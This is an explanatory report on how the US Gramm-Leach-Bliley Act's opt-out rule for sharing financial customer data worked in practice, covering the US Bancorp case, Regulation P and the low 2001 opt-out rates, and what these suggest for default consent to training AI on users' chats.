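# Default Sharing of Customer Data by US Financial Companies and What It Suggests for Consent to AI Training

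## Defaults, consent and the use of personal data to train AI

In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) allows banks, insurers and lenders to share a customer's information with outside companies unless the customer objects, subject to conditions and exceptions. Many developers of artificial intelligence similarly treat silence as permission, training their systems on what people type or post unless those people object. The financial rule has applied for more than 25 years, long enough to show how people respond to opt-out notices. Few writers have argued directly from the financial law to AI training, so the comparison rests mostly on inference from two bodies of evidence that researchers gathered for other reasons.

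### Defaults

A default is what happens to a person's data if the person does nothing. Suppose an online form has an empty tick-box labelled "Notify me about more health surveys". Someone who skips the box gets no email. This is an opt-in, which means the company may not use the address until the person agrees. If the label instead reads "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", the form is an opt-out, and the company may use the address until the person objects. In *To Opt-in or Opt-Out?*, Bellman, Johnson and Lohse (2001) tested the two versions on 134 members of an online panel, each of whom saw only one. They found that 48.2% agreed to further contact under the opt-in wording, compared with 96.3% under the opt-out wording.

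The two boxes differ in both wording and default, so either could have caused the gap. The researchers then tested 235 more people with "yes" and "no" buttons in place of the box. For some of these people, neither button was preselected and the form required an answer. In this group, 88.5% agreed when the question was worded positively and 70.8% when it was worded negatively, so wording alone changed a fair number of answers. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the button experiment with 1,920 people and again found an effect of wording, but no effect of the default. However, the same participants also answered a question about becoming an organ donor, taken from another well-known study, and the default did change their answers to that question.

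Choices with money at stake can show larger gaps. Chandrashekar and colleagues describe an older comparison of car insurance in two neighbouring states. Pennsylvania drivers had the right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. New Jersey drivers had to pay extra for the same right, and 20% bought it. Other differences between drivers in the two states may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

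Defaults often matter a great deal, but nobody can know how much in a given case without counting. They can also fail. Policymakers who use defaults to protect privacy tend to assume that any default will hold for people whose preferences are weak or conflicted. Willis questions this assumption in *Why Not Privacy by Default?*. One reason to doubt it is that the company that profits from one answer usually designs the screen on which people give it.

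### Collecting, using and disclosing

A bank collects data when it records a card payment, uses data internally when it searches its payment records for signs of fraud, and discloses data when it gives a list of customers to an unrelated insurer. Privacy rules may restrict any one of these acts without restricting the others. The legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy problems has separate headings for collecting, processing and disseminating information, and he warns that people who equate privacy with secrecy overlook most of these problems.

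Secondary use, one of the items under processing, matters especially for AI. It is the use of data for a purpose other than the one the person supplied it for. Solove reserves the term for use without consent, but the wider sense is more convenient for discussing defaults, because whether silence amounts to consent is the point in dispute.

US health privacy law sharply separates use from disclosure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines disclosure as releasing information, or giving access to it, "outside the entity holding the information". Use covers the sharing, analysis and application of information "within an entity that maintains such information", as reproduced in *HIPAA Regulations*, the law firm Bricker Graydon's copy of the health rules.

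The financial opt-out applies to disclosure. Regulation P, which implements GLBA's privacy provisions, defines opting out in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Limits on disclosure of nonpublic personal information to nonaffiliated third parties* as "a direction by the consumer that you not disclose nonpublic personal information" to a nonaffiliated third party, subject to exceptions. Nonpublic personal information is, roughly, identifiable financial information about a consumer, and a nonaffiliated third party is a company outside the financial company's corporate group.

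That definition fits AI training poorly. A developer that trains a model on its own users' conversations puts them to a secondary use but need not disclose them to anyone. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which introduced training on consumers' chats with its Claude models, also includes an assurance that Anthropic does not sell users' data to third parties. A company can train on chats without selling them, and an opt-out modelled strictly on the financial one would not cover such training.

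### How personal data enters a model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Personal data comes to affect these parameters in four steps.

A developer first collects training material, then filters it. OpenAI (2025) describes its main sources as publicly available data and data from partnerships with other organisations. It lists sites that mainly compile personal information among its exclusions. It also removes duplicates, which helps because models are most likely to reproduce passages that recur in their training data. But filtering has limits. In its summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it filters to "reduce" personal information, which is a more modest aim than removing it.

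Training is the third step. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers do most of the training on a vast general collection of text (pre-training), then continue with smaller, chosen sets of examples that shape how the model answers (post-training). Conversations with users can be used in either stage, and people may read some of them. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Google's and OpenAI's policies provide for human review of chats.

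The last step is release, when the developer puts the finished model into a product. As King and colleagues point out, language models sometimes memorise personal data and repeat it, so data that a company used only in-house can be shown to a stranger. An objection is also much easier to honour before training than after it, because each person's contribution is spread across the model's parameters rather than kept in a separate file.

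A person's options depend on where the data came from. Much of it comes from scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. For example, the training data for GPT-5.2 included text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, according to OpenAI's summary for that model. Someone whose name appears on a scraped page may have no account with the developer and receive no notice. The usual way to object is through robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated crawlers may copy, but the person named on the page seldom controls that file.

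Website owners often do not set their site's opt-out from AI training themselves. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. On platforms that switched on an opt-out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners had to switch it on themselves. The platforms serve different customers, so the default may not explain the whole gap. These opt-out defaults, unusually, worked against AI developers. The figures reflect the choices of website owners and their suppliers, and are weak evidence of what individuals want done with their own data.

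With conversations, however, the developer knows who is typing and can ask for consent. King and colleagues read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, whose written policies did not address the matter, they relied on a notice in the chatbot. The practice continued in 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that many AI tools collect users' interactions by default to improve the tools. In *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, James (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

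Customer records are the data a company holds because someone uses its other services, such as a bank's payment histories or a social network's posts. King and colleagues found that Microsoft's policy allowed training on data from the Bing search engine and the MSN news site, and that Meta's allowed training on posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. People supplied all of this data for other reasons, often years before the company had a model to train.

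The comparison with financial companies applies mainly to conversations and customer records, because in both cases, as in banking, the company already has a relationship with the person and some way to send a notice and record a reply. A company that scrapes data usually has no relationship with the people concerned and no way to ask them.

### Why compare AI with finance

The United States has no single law on data privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress* (2026) describes GLBA as the most comprehensive of the privacy laws that cover the financial industry. GLBA covers companies that lend, insure, invest or safeguard money, so it offers one of the few chances to observe an opt-out rule across a whole country and many kinds of company. It also lets states set stricter rules, and some have required financial companies to get consent before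 sharing customer data, which allows the two defaults to be compared.

Financial records and chatbot conversations are similar enough for the comparison to be useful. Financial records reveal where people shop, what they owe and sometimes what illnesses they have, and chatbot conversations can be at least as revealing. Financial customers, like chatbot users, have little bargaining power. Few adults can manage without a bank account or insurance, so a customer who dislikes a company's data practices can switch companies but can hardly leave the market. The comparison is a little weaker because people can still give up a chatbot more easily than a bank account, but it becomes stronger as employers, schools and phone makers build AI into things people already have to use.

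GLBA is a precedent for AI only as an example of what happened when legislators chose a particular default. It has no authority over AI, so a legislature drafting rules for chatbots or a company choosing its settings may ignore it. GLBA still applies to a bank that sends customer data to an AI developer, but only because the sender is a bank.

### Six questions to ask of each case

Companies and legislators use the word "opt-out" for arrangements that have little in common. Six questions make them comparable.

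1. What is the default? The answer can vary between customers of the same company. King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the business agrees, while consumers have to object.

2. What is the person told? An opt-out that people have never heard of records no decision. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Most did not know that their data could be used to train models, or that they could opt out. The survey dates from mid-2024, and awareness may have grown since.

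3. How hard is it to object? A switch on the main screen asks less of people than a letter or a form that wants reasons. Some people have no form at all. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, a reporter with US-based Meta accounts, could see an option to object to Meta's use of her information for AI only when she made her connection appear to come from abroad. When she selected it, an error page told her that the form was for people in certain regions.

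4. How many people object? This is the figure that both sides of the argument quote most readily, and it is hard to interpret. A rate of 5% could mean that the other 95% approve, but they may equally have missed the notice or given up on the form. The number needs reading alongside the answers about notice and effort.

5. What does objecting stop? The financial opt-out stops certain disclosures and leaves the company's own use alone. An opt-out from AI training may stop training while the company goes on storing the conversation: under Anthropic's 2025 terms, the company keeps the chats of users who decline for 30 days, against five years for those who agree. People find this distinction difficult. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support how various privacy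 controls would affect them. Being able to delete conversations or accounts had the largest positive effect. Participants had trouble understanding how a training opt-out worked, and many doubted that the controls would do what the companies promised.

6. Who enforces it? Several federal agencies share the job of making and enforcing GLBA's privacy rules. For AI training in the United States there is often no equivalent legal right to enforce. More than 20 states have general privacy laws, but these do not usually give people a broad right to opt out of AI training, according to Jessani, in *Keeping consumer rights top of mind with AI considerations*. Where the law grants no such right, the opt-out exists because the company chose to offer it, and a regulator's role may go no further than holding the company to its own promise.

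## The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999

GLBA was mainly a banking law, meant to let banks, insurers and securities firms join the same corporate groups. Congress took up the privacy rules, in Title V, only in the bill's final year. By then banks were already selling customer data, and no general federal law required them to tell customers or to stop when a customer objected. Title V let most of this sharing continue, provided that companies gave notice and let customers refuse some of it.

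### Banks, insurers and brokers under one roof

After the bank failures of the Great Depression, Congress kept the main branches of finance apart. According to EPIC's *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, a history by a privacy group that wanted a stricter law, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 barred banks from affiliating with securities companies. A 1956 law stopped banks from controlling non-bank companies, and a 1982 amendment kept them out of most insurance business. GLBA repealed parts of these laws.

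Supporters expected the Act to save customers money. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Conference Report on S. 900, Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (1999), Representative Sessions of Texas cited the Treasury Secretary's figure of more than $350 billion a year in fees and commissions for brokerage, insurance and banking. If competition cut that by only 5%, he said, consumers would save about $18 billion.

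Combining the companies also combined their records. Until then, the insurer that held a person's health records was usually a separate company from the bank that held the mortgage and the broker who traded the shares. A 1998 case suggested how a merged group might use its files. NationsBank passed customer information to its securities subsidiary, which persuaded cautious customers to buy high-risk investments. EPIC recounts that many lost large sums, including retired people's savings, and that regulators fined the bank millions of dollars. In another case, a small Californian bank, Charter Pacific, sold millions of card numbers to a company that ran adult websites. The company then billed people for services they had never ordered, including some people who did not own a computer.

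### The case against US Bancorp

The best-known case began in June 1999, while the bill was before Congress. Minnesota's attorney general, Mike Hatch, sued US Bancorp and its subsidiary US Bank for selling customer data to MemberWorks, a Connecticut telemarketing company. *Consumer Privacy in Electronic Commerce* (Budnitz, 2000) describes the complaint in detail. The bank allegedly supplied information on 600,000 checking-account customers and 330,000 credit-card customers. In return it received $4 million plus 22% of the net revenue from sales to those customers.

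The data covered 17 kinds of information, including Social Security numbers, marital status, a "behavior score" and a "bankruptcy score". It also included checking-account and card numbers, according to Chief Marketer's *U.S. Bancorp to Pay $3 Million to Settle Privacy Action* (1999). MemberWorks gave the information to contractors, who phoned customers to sell memberships in a dental and health discount scheme. If a customer asked whether the caller already had the account number, the scripted answer was "No, I personally do not have your account number". Hatch alleged that the bank had approved such scripts, Multinational Monitor (1999) reported. He also alleged that MemberWorks had charged some customers for purchases they had not authorised, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Bank Hit By Another Suit*.

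US Bank's website promised that "all personal information you supply to us will be considered confidential", but its credit card agreement allowed the bank to give cardholder lists to companies whose products customers might value, unless the customer wrote to object. The bank therefore had an opt-out before any federal law required one for such sales. However, the opt-out appeared in a paragraph headed "Affiliate Sharing", even though buyers such as MemberWorks were outside companies.

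Hatch had no privacy statute that directly covered such sales. He relied largely on state laws against consumer fraud and false advertising, along with a right to privacy that Minnesota's courts had recognised only the year before. Budnitz doubted that all of these claims would have held up at trial. The fraud law, for example, applied to statements made in connection with the sale of "merchandise", and a court might have decided that a website's privacy policy was not such a statement. Budnitz also thought a bank that had published no policy, or a vague one, would have been harder to sue, so the law gave banks some reason to promise as little as possible.

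No court decided these questions. The bank denied breaking the law, but two days after the suit it ended its contracts with MemberWorks and other telemarketers, according to Chief Marketer's *U.S. Banks Ends Phone Program, Launches Newspaper Effort*. It settled by the end of the month without admitting wrongdoing, according to MPR News' *US bank settles privacy suit* (1999). The bank agreed to refund Minnesota customers who had paid for the programmes but never used them, and it paid about $3 million to the state and to charities. Budnitz writes that the $3 million equalled all the bank's revenue from sharing data to market non-financial products, although according to the complaint, MemberWorks alone had paid it more than $4 million.

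The accompanying court order went further than the law Congress was about to pass. It banned the bank from sharing customer data with outside companies to market their non-financial products, even if the customer had not objected. It required notice and an opt-out for marketing by affiliates and for marketing of outside companies' financial products. Washington, 37 other states and the District of Columbia joined a further settlement in September 2000, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *settlement us bank helps protect consumer privacy* (2000).

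Other large banks had similar agreements. EPIC cites MemberWorks' securities filings, which showed contracts with 19 of the 25 largest US banks. After the suit, Bank of America and Wells Fargo also said they would end such agreements.

### Opt-in and opt-out in Congress

The Senate had passed its version of the bill 54 to 44 on 6 May, a month before the lawsuit, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 105*. Bank lobbyists responded to the suit by asking Congress to deal with privacy at another time. "You cannot really address this issue in depth in financial modernization," Edward Yingling of the American Bankers Association said in American Banker's *U.S. Bancorp Charged with Selling Data On Customers*. The House nevertheless voted 427 to 1 on 1 July to adopt a privacy amendment, whose text became the starting point for Title V.

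The lopsided vote suggests that the amendment imposed little on anyone. The real disagreement was over whether financial companies should have to get customers' permission before sharing their data. Senator Richard Shelby, a Republican from Alabama, and Representative Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, thought they should. Their allies included the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, and conservative organisations such as the Eagle Forum. One Republican supporter, Joe Barton of Texas, had a personal grievance. A Victoria's Secret shop in his home town had used his details to send a catalogue to his rarely used address in Washington, according to Chief Marketer's *Live From Washington*.

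The opt-in side lost narrowly, according to Multichannel Merchant's *LEGISLATIVE ROUNDUP*. The columnist Robert Scheer, whose article Representative Dennis Kucinich entered in the Congressional Record, blamed the industry's money and put its lobbying spending at $163 million over two years. But that sum covered far more than privacy, and banks had wanted the rest of the bill for decades, so the figure is weak evidence of what defeated Shelby's amendment.

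Supporters of the final text compared it with existing law. Representative Marge Roukema, a sponsor of the House amendment, said the final text added written privacy policies, a right to opt out of sharing with third parties, and a ban on giving account numbers to telemarketers. She agreed with critics that the provisions did not go far enough, but called them a foundation. Negotiators from the two chambers had also accepted an amendment from Senator Paul Sarbanes that left stricter state privacy laws in force, so opponents of the opt-out could still press their case in the states.

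Critics compared the text with what the merged companies could do. The Congressional Record's *Financial Services Act of 1999* (1999) quotes Representative Barney Frank as saying in July that "in some ways we may be making it worse". Both comparisons are fair. Customers gained a right they had previously had only where a state law or a bank's own policy provided it, but the banking provisions removed barriers that had kept customers' records apart, and the new right did not cover most sharing inside the merged groups.

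On 4 November the Senate approved the final text with 90 votes. The House followed the same day by 362 to 57, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 568*. President Clinton signed it on 12 November, but Budnitz quotes him as saying, "I do not believe that the privacy provisions go far enough". Shelby, Markey, Barton and Senator Richard Bryan, who had all voted against the Act, soon sponsored a bill for opt-in consent, as Chief Marketer's *Congress Tries to Reverse Privacy Provisions in Banking Act* reported.

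### Who and what the rules cover

Congress left the details to regulators. The Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information* (2000) was one of several closely matched sets of rules that took effect in November 2000 and required full compliance by July 2001. The Commission had received 640 comments on its draft, and the other agencies had received 8,337. Nearly all the individuals who commented wanted more protection. Many companies wanted a narrower definition of a financial institution, but the Commission refused to adopt one.

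Most of the federal rules are now in Regulation P, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers. The account below uses the August 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (2011). Securities firms and insurers follow separate rules from their own regulators.

The Act defines a financial institution by what a company does, and the definition includes many businesses that most people would not call banks. Mortgage brokers, tax preparers, property appraisers and retailers that issue their own credit cards all qualify, but a grocery shop that lets customers cash cheques does not.

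The regulation protects "consumers", meaning individuals who obtain a financial product mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Business borrowers have no rights under it. Someone who applies for a loan is a consumer even if the lender turns them down. A "customer" is a consumer with a continuing relationship, such as a bank account or a mortgage. A person who withdraws cash from another bank's machine is a consumer of that bank but not its customer. The distinction matters mostly for notices, which customers receive automatically and other consumers often do not.

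Nonpublic personal information includes whatever a consumer tells the company in order to get a product, such as income on a loan application. It also includes records of transactions and anything else the company obtains while providing the product, such as a credit report or data from a website cookie. The fact that someone is a customer counts as well.

The definition excludes publicly available information, such as a name and address in a telephone book. But if a bank uses its account records to pick out people with large balances, the resulting list of names and addresses is nonpublic, even if every entry appears in the telephone book, because the list reveals who has a large balance. The definition also excludes data that does not identify a consumer, such as averages, or records without names, addresses and account numbers.

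### Notice and the right to refuse

A company must give each customer an initial privacy notice by the time the relationship begins, with a few exceptions, such as a loan agreed by telephone. The notice lists the kinds of information the company collects and discloses, the kinds of recipient, and the customer's right to opt out. It need not name any recipient, and can instead use a category such as "non-financial companies" with a few examples, such as retailers and magazine publishers. A company that reserves the right to disclose everything it collects may simply say so, and it may list disclosures it does not yet make but might want to make later. A customer who reads the whole notice may therefore not know whether anyone has received the data.

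The company must deliver the notice in writing, or electronically if the consumer agrees, in a way that it can reasonably expect to reach the consumer. It can mail a copy to the consumer's last known address, but it can't rely on a sign in the branch or an explanation over the telephone. The company does not have to show that anybody read the notice.

Before it discloses nonpublic personal information to a nonaffiliated third party, the company must meet four conditions, unless an exception applies:

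1. It has given the consumer the initial notice.
2. It has given the consumer an opt-out notice, which may be part of the same document.
3. It has allowed a reasonable opportunity to opt out, for which 30 days after posting the notices is sufficient.
4. The consumer has not opted out.

The law makes sharing the default by letting silence satisfy the fourth condition. The regulation also gives an example in which the company gets an actual answer. For a single transaction, such as the purchase of a cashier's cheque, the company can ask the person to decide about sharing before the sale goes through.

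Companies must also give consumers a reasonable way to object. A tick-box on a prominent part of the form, a reply slip, a web form for people who accept electronic notices, or a toll-free telephone number is enough. A company may require one particular method if it is reasonable for that consumer, but it may not make writing a letter of their own the only way to object. The opt-out in US Bank's old card agreement would probably have failed that test.

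People can object at any time, and the company must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. The objection covers information the company already holds and anything it collects later, and it lasts until the person withdraws it. Either holder of a joint account can opt out for both. A customer who closes all accounts and later returns must object again to cover the new relationship.

Customers also receive a notice every year, unless the company shares data only under the exceptions and has not changed its practices. Before the company discloses a new kind of information, or discloses information to a new kind of outside company, it must normally send a revised notice and offer another chance to opt out. It does not have to do either when it adds a recipient of a kind already described in the old notice.

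### What an objection does not stop

Under the most disputed exception, in section 1016.13, customers have no right to opt out of data sharing with service providers or for joint marketing. A bank may give customer data to an outside company that performs services for it, including marketing the bank's own products. It may also share data with another financial institution when the two have a written agreement to offer, endorse or sponsor a financial product together. The bank must mention these arrangements in its initial notice, and its contract must limit the recipient to using the data for the purpose for which it was shared.

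Kucinich read this exception aloud in the House debate and concluded, "So much for the right of privacy". When the agencies drafted their rules, 33 state attorneys general asked some of them for more consumer protection in the joint-marketing provision. EPIC argues that companies can use the exception to evade the opt-out. The contract requirement places real limits on the recipient, but a customer who opts out to avoid marketing may well still receive an offer from an outside insurer that has signed a joint-marketing agreement with the bank.

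Two other sections let companies disclose data without offering an opt-out or giving non-customers the advance notice they would otherwise receive. Section 1016.14 covers disclosures needed to carry out a transaction the consumer has requested, such as settling a card payment. It also lets a lender pass on a borrower's records when it sells the loan to another institution. Section 1016.15 covers fraud prevention, credit reporting, legal demands, auditors and the sale of a business, as well as disclosures the consumer has agreed to. Customers still receive the general notice when they open an account, but for these disclosures it need say little more than that the company shares data for everyday business purposes or as the law permits.

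Few people would want to block most of these disclosures. A bank can hardly settle a payment without telling the other bank about it, and fraudsters would opt out of fraud checks if they could. Opt-in laws need similar exceptions, so the exceptions give little reason to prefer either default. Joint marketing is harder to defend this way, since banks can process payments and detect fraud without it.

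### Limits on recipients

The rules also limit what the company that receives the data may do with it. If a processor obtains a customer list under section 1016.14 to handle accounts, it may use the list for that work and for a few related purposes, such as answering a subpoena. It may not use the list for its own marketing or give it to another company for marketing.

A company that buys a list under the ordinary opt-out rule has much more freedom. It may use the list for its own purposes, and may pass it to another outside company if the original bank could lawfully have done so. Any such transfer must therefore honour the bank's privacy policy and its customers' objections. A customer who doesn't respond to one notice can thus have their data used by a chain of companies they have never dealt with.

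A separate provision, section 1016.12, bans companies from giving account numbers or access codes to nonaffiliated third parties for marketing by telephone, post or email, even if the customer has not opted out. The ban exempts agents who sell the company's own products and cannot charge the account, and shared card programmes whose partners the customer knows about. A company may also pass on an encrypted number if it withholds the key.

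Under these rules, US Bancorp would have had to notify customers before its sale to MemberWorks and remove those who objected, because the joint-marketing exception would not have covered a dental discount scheme. The bank also could not have supplied usable account numbers, which would have made it much harder to charge people who had not agreed to buy anything. But it could still have sold MemberWorks the names, telephone numbers and average balances of everyone who did not object. The Minnesota court order prohibited such a sale altogether.

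### Enforcement

GLBA gives customers no right to sue a company that breaks the Act's privacy rules. It leaves enforcement to each industry's regulators: the banking agencies, the credit-union regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, state authorities for insurers, and the Federal Trade Commission for most of the remaining companies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau joined them after Congress created it in 2010.

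EPIC considers this inadequate and has asked Congress to let individuals sue and to let states enforce the Act alongside federal agencies. The US Bancorp case lends some support to state enforcement, since a state attorney general brought it and the Act as passed gave state attorneys general no enforcement role. Budnitz notes that state attorneys general, and perhaps customers, might still sue under state laws on deceptive practices. Those suits would face the same legal uncertainty as Hatch's.

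### Sharing within a corporate group

GLBA gives customers no way to stop a bank from sharing their information with its affiliates, even though other parts of the Act allowed those affiliates to include insurers and brokers. According to EPIC, a large bank may have over a thousand affiliates, some with no connection to finance.

Much depends on which companies count as affiliates. Under Regulation P, owning 25% of a company's voting shares is enough to make it an affiliate. The order against US Bancorp, in the version that later covered other states, set the threshold at 80%, according to the Kansas Attorney General's *Amended Final Judgment and Order*. A company in which the bank held a 30% stake would therefore be an affiliate under the regulation but not under the order.

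The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), an older law on credit reports, fills part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission explains that under the FCRA, a company may freely share records of its own "transactions or experiences" with a consumer, such as an account history. But it must normally give notice and a chance to opt out before sharing information from elsewhere, including credit reports and details on an application form, with an affiliate. Sharing this information with outside companies is riskier, because the sender could legally become a credit reporting agency and take on all the duties of one. US Bancorp might have faced this problem if the bankruptcy scores it sold came from credit bureaus.

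Congress added another restriction to the FCRA in 2003. An affiliate that receives a consumer's information, including account history, generally may not use it to market its own products to that consumer unless the consumer first receives notice and a chance to opt out. The opt-out lasts at least five years and does not apply if the consumer already does business with the affiliate. Unlike the GLBA opt-out, this one restricts only the use of the data for marketing, so the affiliate can still receive the information and use it for other purposes.

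### One customer and six data flows

Suppose Anna has a mortgage and a credit card with the same bank. She reads its privacy notice and opts out of everything she can under GLBA and the FCRA. She has no accounts with the bank's affiliates.

| Data flow | After Anna opts out | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank sells a list of mortgage customers to an unrelated furniture retailer | Stops | Regulation P, § 1016.10 |
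| 2. The bank gives Anna's mortgage details to an outside insurer, to sell home insurance the two companies offer jointly | Continues | Regulation P, § 1016.13 |
| 3. The bank sends her card payments to an outside processor | Continues | Regulation P, § 1016.14 |
| 4. The bank reports a late mortgage payment to a credit bureau | Continues | Regulation P, § 1016.15 |
| 5. The bank gives her card purchase history to a brokerage it owns | Continues, but the brokerage may not use it to market to her | FCRA, §§ 603 and 624 |
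| 6. The bank gives the same brokerage the income she stated on her mortgage application | Stops | FCRA, § 603 |

The second and fifth flows are the most likely to surprise her. The insurer is an outside company that wants to sell her something, which many people would expect an opt-out to prevent, though its contract with the bank stops it from using her mortgage details for unrelated purposes. The brokerage belongs to the bank, so it can receive and study years of her purchase records, but it cannot use them to choose which funds to advertise to her. If she opened a brokerage account, that restriction would no longer apply.

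If Anna had thrown the notice away, the first and sixth flows would also have continued, and the brokerage could have used her purchases for marketing. The retailer could have used the list for its own purposes. Her objection changes three of the six flows. The amount of data in each flow varies from bank to bank, so the table cannot show what share of all disclosures an opt-out prevents.

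## The 2001 privacy notices and the dispute over why few people opted out

Regulators gave financial companies until 1 July 2001 to send customers their first privacy notices under GLBA. The companies sent more than a billion, but only about 5% of customers are usually estimated to have opted out. Supporters and critics of the law have both accepted that figure but disagree about why it is so low. Some think customers do not much mind what banks do with their data, and others think most customers never understood that they had a choice.

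### The mailing

The banking group FleetBoston began mailing notices to more than 20 million customers on 1 March and spread them over ten weeks so that its call centres could cope. Most arrived in the same envelope as an account statement. Nordstrom, a department store chain that issues credit cards, sent a brochure on heavy glossy paper in purple, green and yellow, with a picture of a laughing woman drinking a latte. According to American Banker's *Opt-Out Notices Give No One a Thrill*, consumer advocates disliked both approaches because people overlooked the inserts and the brochures looked like advertising.

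Nobody knows exactly what the 2001 notices cost. In *Comment on Interagency Proposal to Consider Alternative Forms of Privacy Notices*, Swire (2004) resubmitted his 2002 article, which collected estimates of between 1 billion and 2.5 billion notices. At 33 cents each, postage would come to between $300 million and more than $800 million a year. The true figure was probably lower, because a notice mailed with a bank statement needs no separate postage.

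Many of these notices offered no opt-out under GLBA. FleetBoston, for example, did not have to offer one because it did not share customers' data with outside companies in a way that required it. Most people who called the number on its notice wanted the older opt-out under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers data sharing with affiliates.

### Where the 5% figure came from

The earliest traceable source is Joe Belew, president of the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group. In an interview before the July deadline, reported in American Banker's *Opt-Outs*, he said about 5% of consumers had so far asked their banks not to share their information with third parties. Banks were still sending out notices, and he added that it was too early to know whether the rate would hold.

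By July, American Banker was calling 5% "the unofficial industry figure". Neither article explains who did the counting, or how. The National Association of Attorneys General, which wanted clearer notices, used the same number the following March. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Privacy Notices Need to Be Clear, Short, State AGs Say* (2002), the association cited industry surveys, so its use of the number is not independent corroboration.

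Other estimates were lower. *The Economics of Financial Privacy* (Lacker, 2001) reports a survey by America's Community Bankers, a trade group for savings banks, in which more than half of the members offering an opt-out had an opt-out rate of 1% or less. Swire doubted that the survey was representative because few banks had replied, the finding rested on a small group of them, and nobody knew how clear their notices were. Willis cites a June 2001 ABC News report that put the rate at 0.5%.

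It is also unclear what the 5% is a percentage of. Fewer than a third of the savings banks in the trade group's survey needed to send opt-out notices. If half of the people who received a notice had nothing to opt out of, 5% of recipients would be 10% of those with a choice. The rate also depends on whether it counts people or accounts, since a person with six accounts might object at one company and ignore the other five. The evidence is good enough to conclude that most customers did nothing, but not to give a precise rate.

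### Whether people read and understood the notices

The industry's own polls were encouraging. In a telephone survey of 1,000 consumers commissioned by the American Bankers Association, two-thirds of those who remembered getting a notice said they had read it, according to American Banker. A Harris poll of 1,001 adults for the Securities Industry Association found almost the same share, 67%. BenefitsPRO reported that 84% of the readers in that poll said they could understand the language, and that 73% approved of the opt-out policy.

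However, the two-thirds figures leave out everyone who did not remember receiving a notice. Lacker gives the bankers' result as a share of all consumers, only 36% of whom had read a notice. If both numbers come from the same poll, as seems likely, only a little over half of the people polled remembered getting one. Willis cites another survey in which fewer than 35% did. The Harris poll also relied on readers to judge their own understanding, and people who misunderstand a notice usually don't know it.

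Mark Hochhauser, a readability consultant, analysed the text of 34 notices for the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit group in San Diego. He found that the average notice required the reading level of a third- or fourth-year university student, while only about a quarter of American adults had a degree. Readability scores depend on features such as word and sentence length, so they can show that a text is hard to read but not whether people understood the key point, that doing nothing meant agreeing.

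Some people clearly did not understand the notices. The Clearinghouse ran a campaign to explain the law and heard from about 2,000 people, mostly between May and July. *2001: The GLB Odyssey* (Friery and Givens, 2001), written by two of its staff, sorted these inquiries by how much the writers seemed to know. About 65% knew little, and many of them had heard of the notices only from the news, after throwing their own away. Another 20–25% had seen the notices but were confused by them, and about 10% understood them well. One person had thought they needed to return the form "only IF I WANTED MY INFO SENT OUT". Another assumed that the notices were just promises to respect customers' privacy.

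These 2,000 people chose to write to a privacy group, and the group that did the sorting favoured opt-in, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public. The individual mistakes are more informative. A customer who throws away a notice, believing that this keeps the data private, wants privacy but gets the opposite result, and would be counted among the 95% who did not opt out.

In the weeks before the deadline, a chain email wrongly warned that credit bureaus would start releasing people's credit information to anyone who asked from 1 July. It gave a real telephone number for a different opt-out, the one for pre-approved credit offers. Several hundred worried people contacted the Clearinghouse about the email. Friery and Givens took this as proof that people cared about financial privacy and had not understood the real notices. It is better evidence that people had not understood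 the notices than that they cared about privacy, because the email described something much more alarming than what banks actually did. However, the email was also short and told people exactly what to do.

### How hard it was to object

In the first three weeks of July, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, read the privacy policies of 100 financial institutions that let customers do business online. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Online Banking Privacy* divides them into three groups:

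| What the institution offered | Number |
|---|---|
| Said it did not share data in ways that required an opt-out | 44 |
| Asked for consent first, or had a convenient online opt-out | 22 |
| Offered little or no choice online | 34 |

Thirty of the 44 institutions in the top row reserved the right to share data with marketing partners under the joint-marketing exception. GLBA gave their customers no right to opt out of this sharing.

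The ways customers could opt out varied widely. First Union had a secure web form in English and Spanish, linked from its privacy policy, and a bilingual telephone line. Community First told online customers to call a toll-free number to request a paper form, then fill it in and mail it back at their own expense. Six banks had customers print a form from the website and mail it. Greenpoint Financial required a separate opt-out for each of its business units.

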